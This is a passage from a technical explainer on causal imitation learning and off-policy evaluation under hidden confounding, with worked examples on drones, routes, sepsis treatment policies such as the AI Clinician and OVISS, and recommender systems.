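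Self-delusion can occur only if some of the context is hidden from the model. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small if the observations make the context clear, as when a prompt contains everything the model needs to know. The risk is greatest when the training data come from well-informed people, the prompt is ambiguous, and the model gets little feedback on its actions. Training on the model's own outputs reduces the risk if the feedback shows which outputs were wrong.

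A developer can test for self-delusion by forcing a random action early in a rollout, then showing the policy evidence that the action was wrong. In the five-arm example, a cloned policy repeats the action 63% of the time, though the evidence justifies doing so only 8% of the time.

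## Judging from a causal diagram whether imitation can succeed

A developer can sometimes tell before training that no imitator will match the expert. Suppose a hidden fair coin U decides which of two actions is right. The expert sees the coin, always plays A = U and scores 1. The recordings contain only the actions, so an imitator can copy how often the expert chose each one, but it will be right half the time and score 0.5. If the recordings also contain a signal that agrees with the coin 90% of the time, an imitator that always follows the signal scores 0.9, and no policy with these inputs can do better. (A clone that copies the expert's probabilities given the signal goes against it in 10% of cases, so it scores only 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.)

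More recordings wouldn't close these gaps, because none of them would include the coin. A learner that acts many times can sometimes infer what the expert knew, but here it acts only once.

### The test for a single decision

In the paper with the drone example, Zhang and colleagues gave a test, with a proof, that needs only a causal diagram and a list of the inputs available to the policy. It works even if nobody recorded the reward, as is usual in imitation learning. The test uses four terms.

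- A path is a chain of arrows between two variables, followed in either direction, that visits no variable twice.
- A collider is a variable on a path where two arrowheads meet, as in → W ←.
- The descendants of a variable are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards. Its ancestors are all the variables from which arrows lead to it.
- A set Z of variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendant in Z.

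For an action A that influences the reward Y, a set of variables Z meets the π-backdoor criterion if the policy can observe all of Z before acting and Z blocks every path between A and Y that remains after deleting the arrows that leave A. If such a set exists, a policy that copies p(A | Z) gives the reward the same distribution as the expert's policy does, in every system that fits the diagram. If no such set exists, no method can guarantee this for every such system.

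The deleted arrows represent the action's effects, which are the same whoever chooses the action. The remaining paths run through the expert's reasons for choosing it. In the coin example, the remaining path is A ← U → Y, and only conditioning on U would block it. The signal branches off from U and isn't on this path, so conditioning on the signal doesn't block it. The diagram therefore fails the test with or without the signal.

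In the drone example, the recordings contain the positions and speeds of the cars (Z) but not the tail light of the car in front (L). If the light is relevant to both the driver's action and the reward, the path A ← L → Y stays open and the diagram fails the criterion. If the light influences the driver but not the reward, the remaining paths are A ← Z → Y and A ← L ← Z → Y, and Z blocks both. For the reward, the driver's reactions to the light are then equivalent to random variation, so copying p(A | Z) is enough.

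A failed test doesn't mean that imitation will go badly. If the signal agrees with the coin 99.9% of the time, the imitator scores 0.999, but the diagram is the same and still fails the test.

### Why an extra input can do harm

Tagor and colleagues show that giving the policy every recorded variable can go wrong. In their example, a robot chooses between two routes. The sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time. The exposed route always succeeds in calm weather and never in wind. Wind blows a quarter of the time in the recordings, so both routes succeed equally often. The expert can't detect the wind and takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one in two thirds of cases. The learner doesn't know which way the expert faced. It has a compass, but wind reverses the reading.

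| Policy | Agrees with the expert's route | Success, wind 25% of the time | Success, wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 75% | 58% |
| Copies how often the expert took each route | 56% | 75% | 58% |
| Always takes the sheltered route | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Follows the compass | 75% | 69% | 40% |

Using the compass improves the prediction of the expert's choice but makes the results worse, even before the weather changes. The expert's heading and the wind both affect the compass reading, which makes the compass a collider on the path from heading through compass and wind to success. Heading and wind are independent, but they become related once the reading is known, much as two dice become related once their sum is known. A policy that follows the compass takes the exposed route in two thirds of the windy cases, and that route always fails in wind. Unlimited data would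 help in the brake lamp example but not here, because the compass would still improve the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation based on highway recordings, where the extra input was the braking of a car to the left. They measured the distance between the imitator's reward distribution and the expert's, which is zero for a perfect match. The distance was 0.0018 without the extra input and 0.2937 with it.

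Developers need to check only one set of inputs, which contains every available input that is an ancestor of the action or the reward. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) proved that if any set passes, this one does too. In the route example, no arrows leave the compass, so it isn't in this set. Learning from a smaller set that also passes may take less data.

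A diagram that also records when each arrow applies can show that imitation will work where a plain diagram can't. Suppose a hidden variable influences the driver only in light traffic and the reward only in heavy traffic. The plain diagram contains both arrows, so it doesn't show that imitation can succeed, but copying the driver separately for each traffic level works. Jamshidi and colleagues proved that deciding whether imitation can succeed in such cases is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them.

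### When the numbers rescue a failed diagram

The test ignores the recorded probabilities, and these can make imitation possible after a diagram fails. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a hidden variable influences both the action and the outcome, but the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate variable W. The effect of each action then follows from the recordings by what is known as the front-door formula:

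p(y | do(a)) = Σ_w p(w | a) · Σ_a′ p(y | w, a′) · p(a′)

The first factor describes how the action changes W. The inner sum describes how W changes the outcome, averaged over the expert's actions. In the example, the formula gives a success rate of 82% for action 0 and 18% for action 1, so always choosing action 0 matches the expert's success rate of 82%. A clone that copies the expert's action frequencies chooses action 0 in 82% of cases and succeeds only 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 70% of the time.

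This calculation needs recorded outcomes. If nobody recorded the reward, another recorded variable can sometimes replace it, provided that the action affects the reward only through that variable. The developer then looks for a policy that gives this substitute the same distribution as in the recordings. For a yes-or-no substitute, let r be the share of "yes" in the recordings, and r₀ and r₁ the shares that actions 0 and 1 would produce. The policy should choose action 1 with probability (r − r₀)/(r₁ − r₀), if this lies between 0 and 1. (The published formula swaps the two actions.) In a test where W was an image of a digit, the distance between the policy's reward distribution and the expert's was 0.0634 with this approach and 0.1900 with cloning.

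### Several decisions in a row

Suppose a driver hears on the radio which of two roads is open, picks the lane for that road, and follows it. After the lane choice, a sign comes into view that shows which road is open. A learner imitating the driver has no radio, so it picks the wrong lane half the time. If it then follows the lane, it ends up on the closed road just as often. If it follows the sign instead, and can turn onto either road from either lane, it always takes the open road.

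The lane and the sign agree in every recording, so cloning has no basis for choosing between them. The driver turned because of the lane, so a policy that relies on the true causes of the expert's actions fails here. De Haan and colleagues' advice to use those causes assumes that the learner sees everything the expert saw.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) extended the test to such cases. The extended test starts with the last action and works backwards.

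1. For each action, redraw the diagram as if the imitator were already taking all the later ones. This means deleting the arrows into each later action and adding arrows from the inputs chosen for it.
2. The action passes if its inputs block every path to the reward once the arrows leaving the action are gone, as in the test for a single decision.
3. It also passes if it is no longer an ancestor of the reward, because later actions make up for any mistake.

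The lane choice passes under the third rule. The whole sequence can be imitated in every system that fits the diagram if and only if some choice of inputs lets every action pass. Kumor and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds such inputs in polynomial time.

Step 1 is necessary because an imitated action may no longer fit with later ones. Let U₁ and U₂ be hidden fair coins with values 0 and 1. The expert's first action equals U₁. A recorded reading is then 1 if the two coins differ and 0 if they match, and the expert's second action copies it. Success requires the sum of the two actions and U₂ to be even, which it always is for the expert. An imitator cannot see U₁, so it has to guess the first action, and it succeeds only half the time whatever it does next. This diagram nevertheless satisfies an older sequential criterion, designed for estimating the effect of a fixed series of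 actions.

Such examples are worst cases. Kumor and colleagues also sampled 10,000 random systems for each of several diagrams. In a diagram like the one with the lane and the sign, the average gap between the expert's and the clone's expected reward was 0.04% with the right inputs, 0.27% with only the expert's own recorded inputs, and 0.26% with all available inputs. In a diagram where no inputs pass, the average gap was only 0.19%. The wrong inputs mattered much more in a system they designed to expose the problem.

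### Longer tasks

For a task of 2,000 steps, the search for inputs took Tagor and colleagues 4.1 hours, and the list of inputs grew with every step. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, published in July 2026, shortens the search by assuming that hidden influences reach back at most k steps and that the diagram looks the same at every step. The developer runs the search on a diagram of k + 1 steps, which takes seconds, and reuses the result throughout the task.

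Tagor and colleagues combined these inputs with two existing methods that also let the learner practise. SQIL applies reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every recorded expert step and 0 for every step of the learner's own. IQ-Learn estimates values that imply a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Both used up to two million practice steps, so this approach needs a simulator or a safe place to practise.

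The tests of these methods used robots that walk through simulated mazes. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks in a hidden wind, and the learner receives, instead of the robot's true orientation, the reading of a compass that the wind disturbs. In HumanoidMaze, hidden tremors disturb a vibration sensor, whose reading replaces the true velocity of the robot's centre of mass. The causal versions of the methods leave out the disturbed sensor. The wind and tremors followed a different pattern in the final tests than in training.

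| Success rate | AntMaze, medium | AntMaze, large | HumanoidMaze, medium | HumanoidMaze, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Causal cloning | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 3.0% |
| Best of the four ordinary versions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

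In the ant mazes, the versions without the compass often succeeded, while those with it never did. The last column is weak evidence because the expert nearly always failed there and most of the methods had only 100 attempts. During training, when the wind followed its original pattern, the versions with and without the compass earned about the same reward, so tests under those conditions would have missed the fault.

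How much the causal versions help depends on how misleading the sensor is. In the medium ant maze with 15% of the full disturbance, ordinary SQIL succeeded in 80.2% of attempts and causal SQIL in 86.5%, while ordinary GAIL did better than causal GAIL, with 80.5% against 76.6%. With 50% of the full disturbance, ordinary SQIL never succeeded.

These experiments don't test the guarantee itself, because the expert uses the robot's orientation, which the learner can't see. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the strict criterion. The results show the value of leaving out one misleading sensor. A removal test could also have identified that sensor, but only if the developer had varied the wind.

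### Instruments and proxies

Other methods don't need a full diagram, but they make stronger assumptions about how the hidden variable behaves. For example, in a second 2022 paper, Swamy and colleagues use past states as instruments for cases where random disturbances in the expert's actions last more than one step (temporally correlated noise). An instrument is a variable that influences the policy's input but is unrelated to the noise in the action.

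Suppose a pilot steers a drone back towards a line. Let sₜ be its distance from the line, aₜ its recorded movement and vₜ a random gust with variance 1 that lasts two steps:

aₜ = −0.5 sₜ + vₜ + vₜ₋₁, and sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ

The pilot's rule is to correct half the distance at each step. But the gust vₜ₋₁ influences both sₜ, because it has already moved the drone, and aₜ. The variance of sₜ is 4 and its covariance with the noise is 1, so least squares estimates the coefficient on sₜ as −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25. Even with unlimited recordings, the clone corrects only a quarter of the distance.

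The earlier state sₜ₋₁ came before both gusts in aₜ, so it can serve as an instrument. Dividing its covariance with aₜ (−1.5) by its covariance with sₜ (3) gives −0.5, the pilot's true rule. The method depends on knowing how long the noise lasts, because if gusts lasted three steps, sₜ₋₁ would no longer be independent of the noise and the developer would have to use an older state.

Noisy measurements of the hidden variable can help in a different way. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider an expert who reacts to a hidden condition, such as road friction, that the learner's sensors measure badly. They look for the action the expert would choose most often if someone intervened to set the current state.

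In made-up numbers, roads are icy 60% of the time, but only 20% of the time when the car is going fast, because drivers slow down on ice. At high speed, the expert brakes exactly when the road is icy. A clone that sees only the speed therefore learns not to brake, although the expert would brake in 60% of cases if every car had to go fast. To recover the 60% from the recordings, the developer splits the high-speed cases by the car's previous speed:

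| | Sensor reports ice | Expert brakes |
|---|---|---|
| High speed now, high speed before | 26% | 10% |
| High speed now, low speed before | 50% | 50% |
| All recordings, whatever the speed | 56% | To be estimated for high speed |

Between the first two rows, 24 more points of ice reports go with 40 more points of braking. The sensor reports ice in 56% of all recordings, 6 points more than in the second row, which implies a braking rate of 50 + 6 × 40/24 = 60%. The developer doesn't need to know how accurate the sensor is. For more than two conditions, the same calculation uses matrices:

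p(A | do(s)) = P(A | Z, s) · P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ · P(W)

Here, s is the current state, Z is the previous state, and W is the measurement. The method requires the previous state to affect the action only through the current state and the hidden condition, and the measurement to depend only on the hidden condition. The previous state and the measurement must also vary enough with that condition. If the sensor reported ice equally often in the first two rows, the calculation would divide by zero.

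The resulting policy uses only the current state, so in this example it brakes at high speed even on the 40% of roads that are dry. The method is meant for cases where the sensor or the link between speed and ice may change. Bo and Ghassami say that if nothing changes, ordinary cloning with the measurements included is usually better. They tested their method on real intensive-care records with simulated treatment decisions. It made fewer errors than cloning when the patients or the measurement errors changed, but the simulated decisions followed a rule that suited the method.

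Both calculations find a function whose error averages zero in every group of cases with the same past. For the drone, the error is aₜ minus the predicted movement, and the past is sₜ₋₁. For the icy road, the error is the braking decision minus a function of the sensor reading and current speed, and each group has the same previous and current speed. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls this kind of equation a conditional moment restriction. Its algorithms for imitating an expert who knows more than the learner solve such equations.

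### When a hidden context changes its frequency

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* studies the case where a context is missing from the recordings but visible to the policy in use, and the mix of contexts may have changed since the recordings were made. Suppose a care robot should start with the left sleeve for one kind of patient and the right sleeve for another. The recordings don't show each patient's kind, but 70% of them start with the left sleeve. If 70% of patients are of kind 1, both now and in the recordings, then kind 1 must need the left sleeve first. But if the mix may have changed, kind 1 could have made up 30% of the recorded patients and needed the right sleeve first. Both explanations fit the recordings, and a robot that picks the wrong one will start with the wrong sleeve for every patient.

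The paper proves that this can happen whenever the context doesn't affect how situations change and there are at least as many contexts as actions. Imitation is easier if the reward doesn't depend on the context. A policy that reproduces the recorded mix of situations and actions then earns the expert's recorded average reward. The paper states that such a policy is optimal, but after a shift another policy could earn more, for example if easy contexts have become more common.

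If the developer can measure rewards in the new environment, the recordings remain useful after an unknown shift. The paper's method combines reinforcement learning with a bonus for resembling the expert. It repeatedly reweights the recorded runs to match the learner's situations and actions as closely as possible.

### What if the diagram is wrong?

The main objection to these tests is that someone has to supply the diagram. Kumor and colleagues reply that this is unavoidable, because any learner in a world with hidden variables needs knowledge from outside the data. The causal hierarchy theorem supports this reply, but it doesn't guarantee that a developer's diagram is correct. Tagor and colleagues warn that one missing arrow from a hidden variable to the action can lead to the wrong choice of inputs and a biased policy.

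Recordings can expose some mistakes in a diagram. For instance, the diagram in the route example implies that the compass reading is unrelated to the goal's location, and a developer can check this against the recordings. But the arrow that determines the result may connect two variables that nobody recorded. In the drone example, the passing and failing diagrams differ only in the arrow from the tail light to the reward. Both diagrams can produce the same recordings, so no statistical test on the recordings can show which diagram is right.

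Leaving a real arrow out of the diagram can make imitation look possible when it isn't. For a single decision with the same available inputs, adding an unnecessary arrow can only make the test too strict, because an extra arrow can open paths but never block them. A developer who is unsure whether an arrow exists should therefore draw it, then ask the expert about each arrow whose removal would let the diagram pass the test. If the expert can't rule out any of these arrows, recording the hidden variable is safer than relying on a diagram that omits one of them.

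## How hidden confounders bias value estimates from logged data

A developer who wants to improve on the recorded decisions, rather than just copy them, has to estimate the value of each action. Hidden confounding can make the better of two actions look worse.

Suppose a hospital has logged 1,000 patients with the same disease. Half are severely ill, but the log doesn't record severity. The doctors can see it, and they treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Treatment raises the survival rate from 0.4 to 0.5 in severe cases and from 0.8 to 0.9 in mild ones.

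| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 survive | 40 of 100 survive |
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 survive | 320 of 400 survive |
| Survival in the log | 290 of 500 (0.58) | 360 of 500 (0.72) |
| Survival if everyone had this treatment status | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Treatment helps both groups, yet in the log it appears to lower survival by 14 percentage points. An offline learner would therefore select a policy of never treating and estimate its survival rate at 72%. The policy's true survival rate is 60%, which is lower than the 65% the doctors achieved.

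### The assumption behind the estimates

Standard off-policy evaluation methods assume sequential ignorability, which means that, given the recorded history up to a decision, the logged action is independent of the states and rewards that would follow under each possible sequence of actions. The hospital's log violates this assumption because 82% of the untreated patients would have survived if treated, compared with 58% of the patients the doctors did treat.

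*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) says that researchers often leave this assumption unstated, and that it almost never holds when the behaviour policy is unknown. Doctors, for example, act on what they see at the bedside and what patients tell them, and much of this never reaches the electronic record.

Under sequential ignorability, and if the log covers the new policy's actions, the importance-sampling formula gives the value of a new policy π:

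V(π) = E[ Y · Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / π_b(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here Y is the total reward of a logged run, hₜ is the recorded history before decision t, aₜ is the logged action and π_b is the behaviour policy. The ratios give more weight to runs that the new policy would produce more often than the behaviour policy did.

To evaluate "always treat" in the example, we need the probability of treatment. If the log omits severity, we estimate this probability as 0.5 for everyone, so each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each untreated patient a weight of 0. The estimate is 290 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.58. If the log includes severity, treated severe cases get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and treated mild cases a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is (200 × 1.25 + 90 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.70, which is correct.

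If the doctors' decisions depend on a hidden variable u, the formula therefore has the wrong denominator. The right one is π_b(aₜ | hₜ, uₜ), which nobody can estimate from a log without u. Predicting the outcome from the recorded variables and the action doesn't avoid the problem, because the prediction for treated patients is again 0.58. Doubly robust methods combine an outcome model with importance weights so that either can correct an error in the other, but here both are wrong because u is missing.

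### Bias can grow with the number of decisions

Namkoong and colleagues show how large this bias can get with an example in which the actions have no effect. A hidden fair coin sets the outcome of each run to 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The decision-maker knows how the coin landed and is slightly more likely to act when it lands heads. The sensitivity parameter Γ is the factor by which the coin changes the odds of acting. With Γ = 2, the decision-maker acts 59% of the time on heads and 41% on tails.

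In runs with ten decisions, a run in which the decision-maker acts every time is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely on heads as on tails, so 32 of every 33 such runs end well. Importance sampling uses only these runs to evaluate "always act", which gives an estimate of 32/33. By the same reasoning, its estimate for "never act" is 1/33, although the true value of both policies is 0.5.

For T decisions, the estimate for "always act" is Γ^(T/2) / (1 + Γ^(T/2)), which gives these values for Γ = 2:

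| Decisions per run | Estimate for "always act" | Estimate for "never act" | True value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

Collecting more data doesn't reduce this bias. In a log of a million ten-decision runs, the decision-maker would always act in about 2,450, and about 2,380 of those would end well. The proportion would be the same in a larger log. Weaker confounding also accumulates over decisions. With Γ = 1.1 and 20 decisions, the estimate for "always act" is 0.72.

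The example is close to a worst case, because a single hidden variable pushes every decision in the same direction and fully determines the outcome. Namkoong and colleagues argue that in many applications, hidden information mainly affects one decision. In an emergency department, for instance, unrecorded conditions such as undiagnosed heart failure may affect how soon a patient gets antibiotics, while later treatment follows protocols based on recorded measurements. In such cases, one can calculate useful bounds on a policy's value.

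### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute about a policy learned from hospital logs concerns the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 dose combinations every four hours. Its reward is survival after 90 days. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) quotes an estimate that models of this kind could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

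In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues evaluated a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives fluids or vasopressors. It usually scored higher than the doctors' policy, although no doctor would withhold these drugs from every patient with sepsis.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that this score reflects only the healthiest patients, because the evaluation discards everyone who received a drug. They added that if the same bias had shaped the AI Clinician, it would mostly recommend no drugs. Instead, it recommends higher average doses of vasopressors than the doctors gave.

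The second argument is good evidence against a strong bias towards withholding drugs, but it doesn't rule out other biases. The first argument implies that the evaluation method can give a high score to a bad policy. Importance sampling should correct for the good health of untreated patients by giving extra weight to the few very sick patients who received no drugs. It can't if the log contains no such patients, or if the recorded variables don't show how sick patients were. We can't tell from the zero-drug score alone which of these happened.

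Jeter and colleagues also worried that the method would recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. Common treatments have consistently poor results in these patients, so a rare treatment can look better by chance. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had limited the system to actions doctors took relatively often. Doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237.

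*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) examined such states in a replication with 20,090 intensive-care admissions. In 15 states, doctors had taken the recommended action at most 1% of the time. One of these states occurred 632 times in the training data, mostly with near-normal measurements. Doctors most often gave very little fluid and no vasopressor, a choice they made 161 times. The learned policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and a substantial dose of vasopressor, a combination doctors had chosen only six times.

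Ji and colleagues then compared the model's predictions with the notes of a patient who had been in this state while recovering well from heart surgery. The recommended fluids would probably have increased the patient's risk of fluid in the lungs. In two of the model's five simulated courses, the patient left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, which is clinically implausible.

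The dispute about reproducibility was less informative. Jeter and colleagues used their own model and 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues objected that including only these patients leaves out some of the hardest decisions, namely whether to start a drug. They also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and far from ready to direct treatment.

### OVISS and the E-value

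A more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), addresses confounding more openly. It used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 US hospitals. All were in septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, and were already receiving the vasopressor norepinephrine. The learned rule specifies each hour whether to add a second drug, vasopressin.

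In records from hospitals outside the training data, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The rule would also have started it earlier (a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5) and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

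This figure compares patients whose care happened to match the rule with patients whose care didn't, and these groups may differ in other ways. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* instead describes it as a 19% reduction in the odds of death compared with usual care. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of more vigilant care. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a 2026 study of another learned treatment policy, similarly warns that patients whose treatment matches the policy may simply be better managed.

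To show how much hidden confounding it would take to explain the result, Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. The calculation begins by converting the odds ratio to an approximate risk ratio. For a common outcome such as death from septic shock, the usual approximation is the square root, √0.81 = 0.90. Because this is below 1, we take its inverse, R = 1/0.90 = 1.11. Then

E = R + √(R · (R − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46.

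Suppose that delay in removing the source of the infection is the hidden factor. It could explain the whole association if it were 1.46 times as common among patients whose care departed from the rule and raised the risk of death by a factor of 1.46, beyond what the recorded variables account for. (Kalimouttou and colleagues describe a factor that increases both adherence to the rule and mortality, but such a factor would hide a benefit, not create one.)

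An E-value is the minimum strength a hidden factor needs to explain away the whole effect. A factor with both ratios at 1.46 does so only if all the patients whose care departed from the rule had it. If only half of them did, it would account for an apparent risk ratio of 0.94 rather than 0.90, so a less common factor has to be stronger. A weaker factor could explain away just the statistical significance. Applying the formula to 0.91, the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, gives an E-value of about 1.27.

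Whether 1.46 is reassuring depends on what is missing from the records. In the hospital example, severe illness is four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and it triples the risk of death without treatment. OVISS adjusted for many measures of severity, so any remaining confounding is probably weaker than that. But Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, point out that the study lacked data on antibiotics, bacterial cultures and control of the infection's source, and conclude that relatively small unobserved differences could influence the results.

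*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) shows how strongly doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment can affect such comparisons. In one of the databases OVISS used, 53.8% of patients who received vasopressin early died in hospital, compared with 38.1% of those who received norepinephrine alone. The vasopressin group was sicker from the start and needed a median vasopressor dose more than twice as high. After adjustment for 24 recorded variables, the estimated difference in 14-day hospital mortality was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval from −7.8 to +5.5. The recorded variables seem to account for most of the raw difference, but we can't tell from the data how much an unrecorded variable would change the estimate.

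OVISS also included two tests that should find an association only if something was wrong, and neither found one. One used death in odd-numbered versus even-numbered time blocks as the outcome. A hidden factor that makes death more likely should do so in both kinds of block, so this test would probably miss it. The main result was also sensitive to modelling choices. When the researchers gave later rewards slightly less weight, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and was no longer statistically significant. The result also lost significance with two-hour time steps and with equal weights for the parts of the reward.

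### Comparison with randomised trials

Randomised trials assign treatment by chance, so hidden variables can't influence who gets it. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of trials of vasopressin and similar drugs in septic shock, which found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). They consider the benefit in OVISS larger than expected and advise caution.

The estimates of 0.81 and 0.95 differ partly because the first is an odds ratio and the second is a risk ratio. Converted to an approximate risk ratio, the OVISS estimate is 0.90 (0.85 to 0.95), and its interval overlaps with the trials' interval. The trials also made a different comparison, between patients who did and didn't receive the drug, while OVISS compared care that did and didn't follow a rule about when to start it.

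The timing also differed. In VASST, a trial with 778 patients, vasopressin started on average 11.9 hours after a patient qualified, according to NEJM Clinician, while the median under the OVISS rule is 4 hours after the onset of shock. But not all trials started late. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026) reports that patients in the VANISH trial started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.16 μg/kg/min, slightly below the 0.20 of the OVISS rule. Confounding could explain the larger benefit in OVISS, but so could better timing or chance, and these comparisons can't separate these explanations.

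A trial that randomises timing would be more informative. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial* describes VASSPR, which assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 μg/kg/min. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists a completion date of July 31, 2026 and a deadline of July 31, 2027 for reporting results. VASSPR will test whether earlier vasopressin helps, but it will not test the OVISS rule, which also uses organ function, blood lactate and time since shock began.

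No randomised trial measuring survival under either learned policy seems to have reported results by late 2026. When the AI Clinician came out, Imperial BRC (2018) announced that the next step was a trial in UK hospitals. According to its MedPath registry entry, a later pilot study assesses whether doctors consider the suggested doses appropriate and whether they would change their prescriptions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares physicians' choices on patient cases with experts' ratings. Such studies can catch implausible advice, but experts may share the beliefs that shaped the logged decisions, and their agreement doesn't show that patients would live longer.

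### Recommender systems

Companies that recommend videos or music also use logs to compare policies before deploying them. Confounding can occur even though the company's own software made the logged decisions. The software may use information about users that is never logged, and analysts often have to estimate its action probabilities afterwards.

*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) illustrates this bias with two items and two kinds of user. Every user likes the popular item with probability 0.7. Fans always like the niche item, and other users never do. Suppose that 40% of users are fans and that the system shows 90% of users in each group the item that suits them better. The system then shows the niche item to 42% of all users, made up of 36% who are fans and 6% who aren't, so the item's success rate in the log is 36/42, or 86%.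 An analyst who can't see which users are fans would rank it above the popular item, even though only 40% of users would like it if everyone saw it.

In Jeunen and London's simulation, this kind of error persisted even with two million logged recommendations. The ranking became correct only when the logging system chose more randomly. If 40% of users are fans, a correct ranking requires the system to show at least 22% of users the item that suits them less.

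Jeunen and London also prove that a common check on importance weights can't detect confounding. The check tests whether the weights average 1, as correct weights should. But if analysts estimate the action probabilities from the log's own frequencies, the weights average 1 with or without confounding. In the hospital example, 500 patients have a weight of 2 and 500 have a weight of 0, so the weights pass the check.

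Recommender systems can run randomised tests more readily than hospitals, because showing someone a random video is easy and usually harmless. *PUID* (2026) describes a public dataset, KuaiRec, that combines 1,325,197 interactions from ordinary logs with 270,180 from randomised exposure. *When Category Means Move* (2026) uses randomly inserted recommendations to audit similar logs from the KuaiRand dataset. If the estimate from the ordinary log differs from the randomised result for the same users, items and period by more than chance can explain, something in the log-based method is wrong, and confounding is one of the most likely causes.

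### Telling confounding from poor coverage

Poor coverage can also make a bad policy look good. If doctors rarely took an action, its estimated value depends on a few patients, and a learner that searches for the highest estimate will tend to choose actions whose few patients happened to do well. Unlike hidden confounding, this problem can be detected from the log, which records how often doctors took each action.

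Developers commonly check coverage with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the importance weight of each run. It is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. Good coverage does not show whether confounding has biased the estimate. For "always treat" in the hospital example, the effective sample size is 500 out of 1,000, which is plenty, but the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 0.58 runs from about 0.54 to 0.62, far below the true value of 0.70.

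Coverage is often very poor in real sepsis logs. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 2.46 out of 500 patients for a policy fitted to the doctors' actions, and cites an earlier study with 3.33 out of 2,531. Long sequences make this hard to avoid. If a policy matches the doctors on 90% of decisions, it matches them on every decision in only 35% of ten-decision runs (0.9¹⁰) and 0.5% of 50-decision runs.

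A log can also lack useful variation even when no single action is rare. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models to predict how sepsis severity would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. The models did almost equally well with and without information about fluids and vasopressors. Doctors' doses did vary, but apparently without measurably affecting short-term severity. The models may also have failed to use the treatment information. If treatment effects are this hard to detect, even a small amount of confounding could outweigh them.

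The two problems respond differently to changes in the data or the policy:

| Change | Effect on confounding | Effect on poor coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more records of the same kind | None | Helps if the log contains the action at least occasionally |
| Limit the policy to common actions | Doesn't remove it | Helps |
| Exclude patients who almost always or almost never get the treatment | Doesn't remove it | Helps, but the result no longer applies to those patients |
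| Record the missing variable | Removes it if nothing else is missing | Can make it worse |
| Randomise some decisions | Removes it for those decisions | Helps if the randomisation includes the rare actions |

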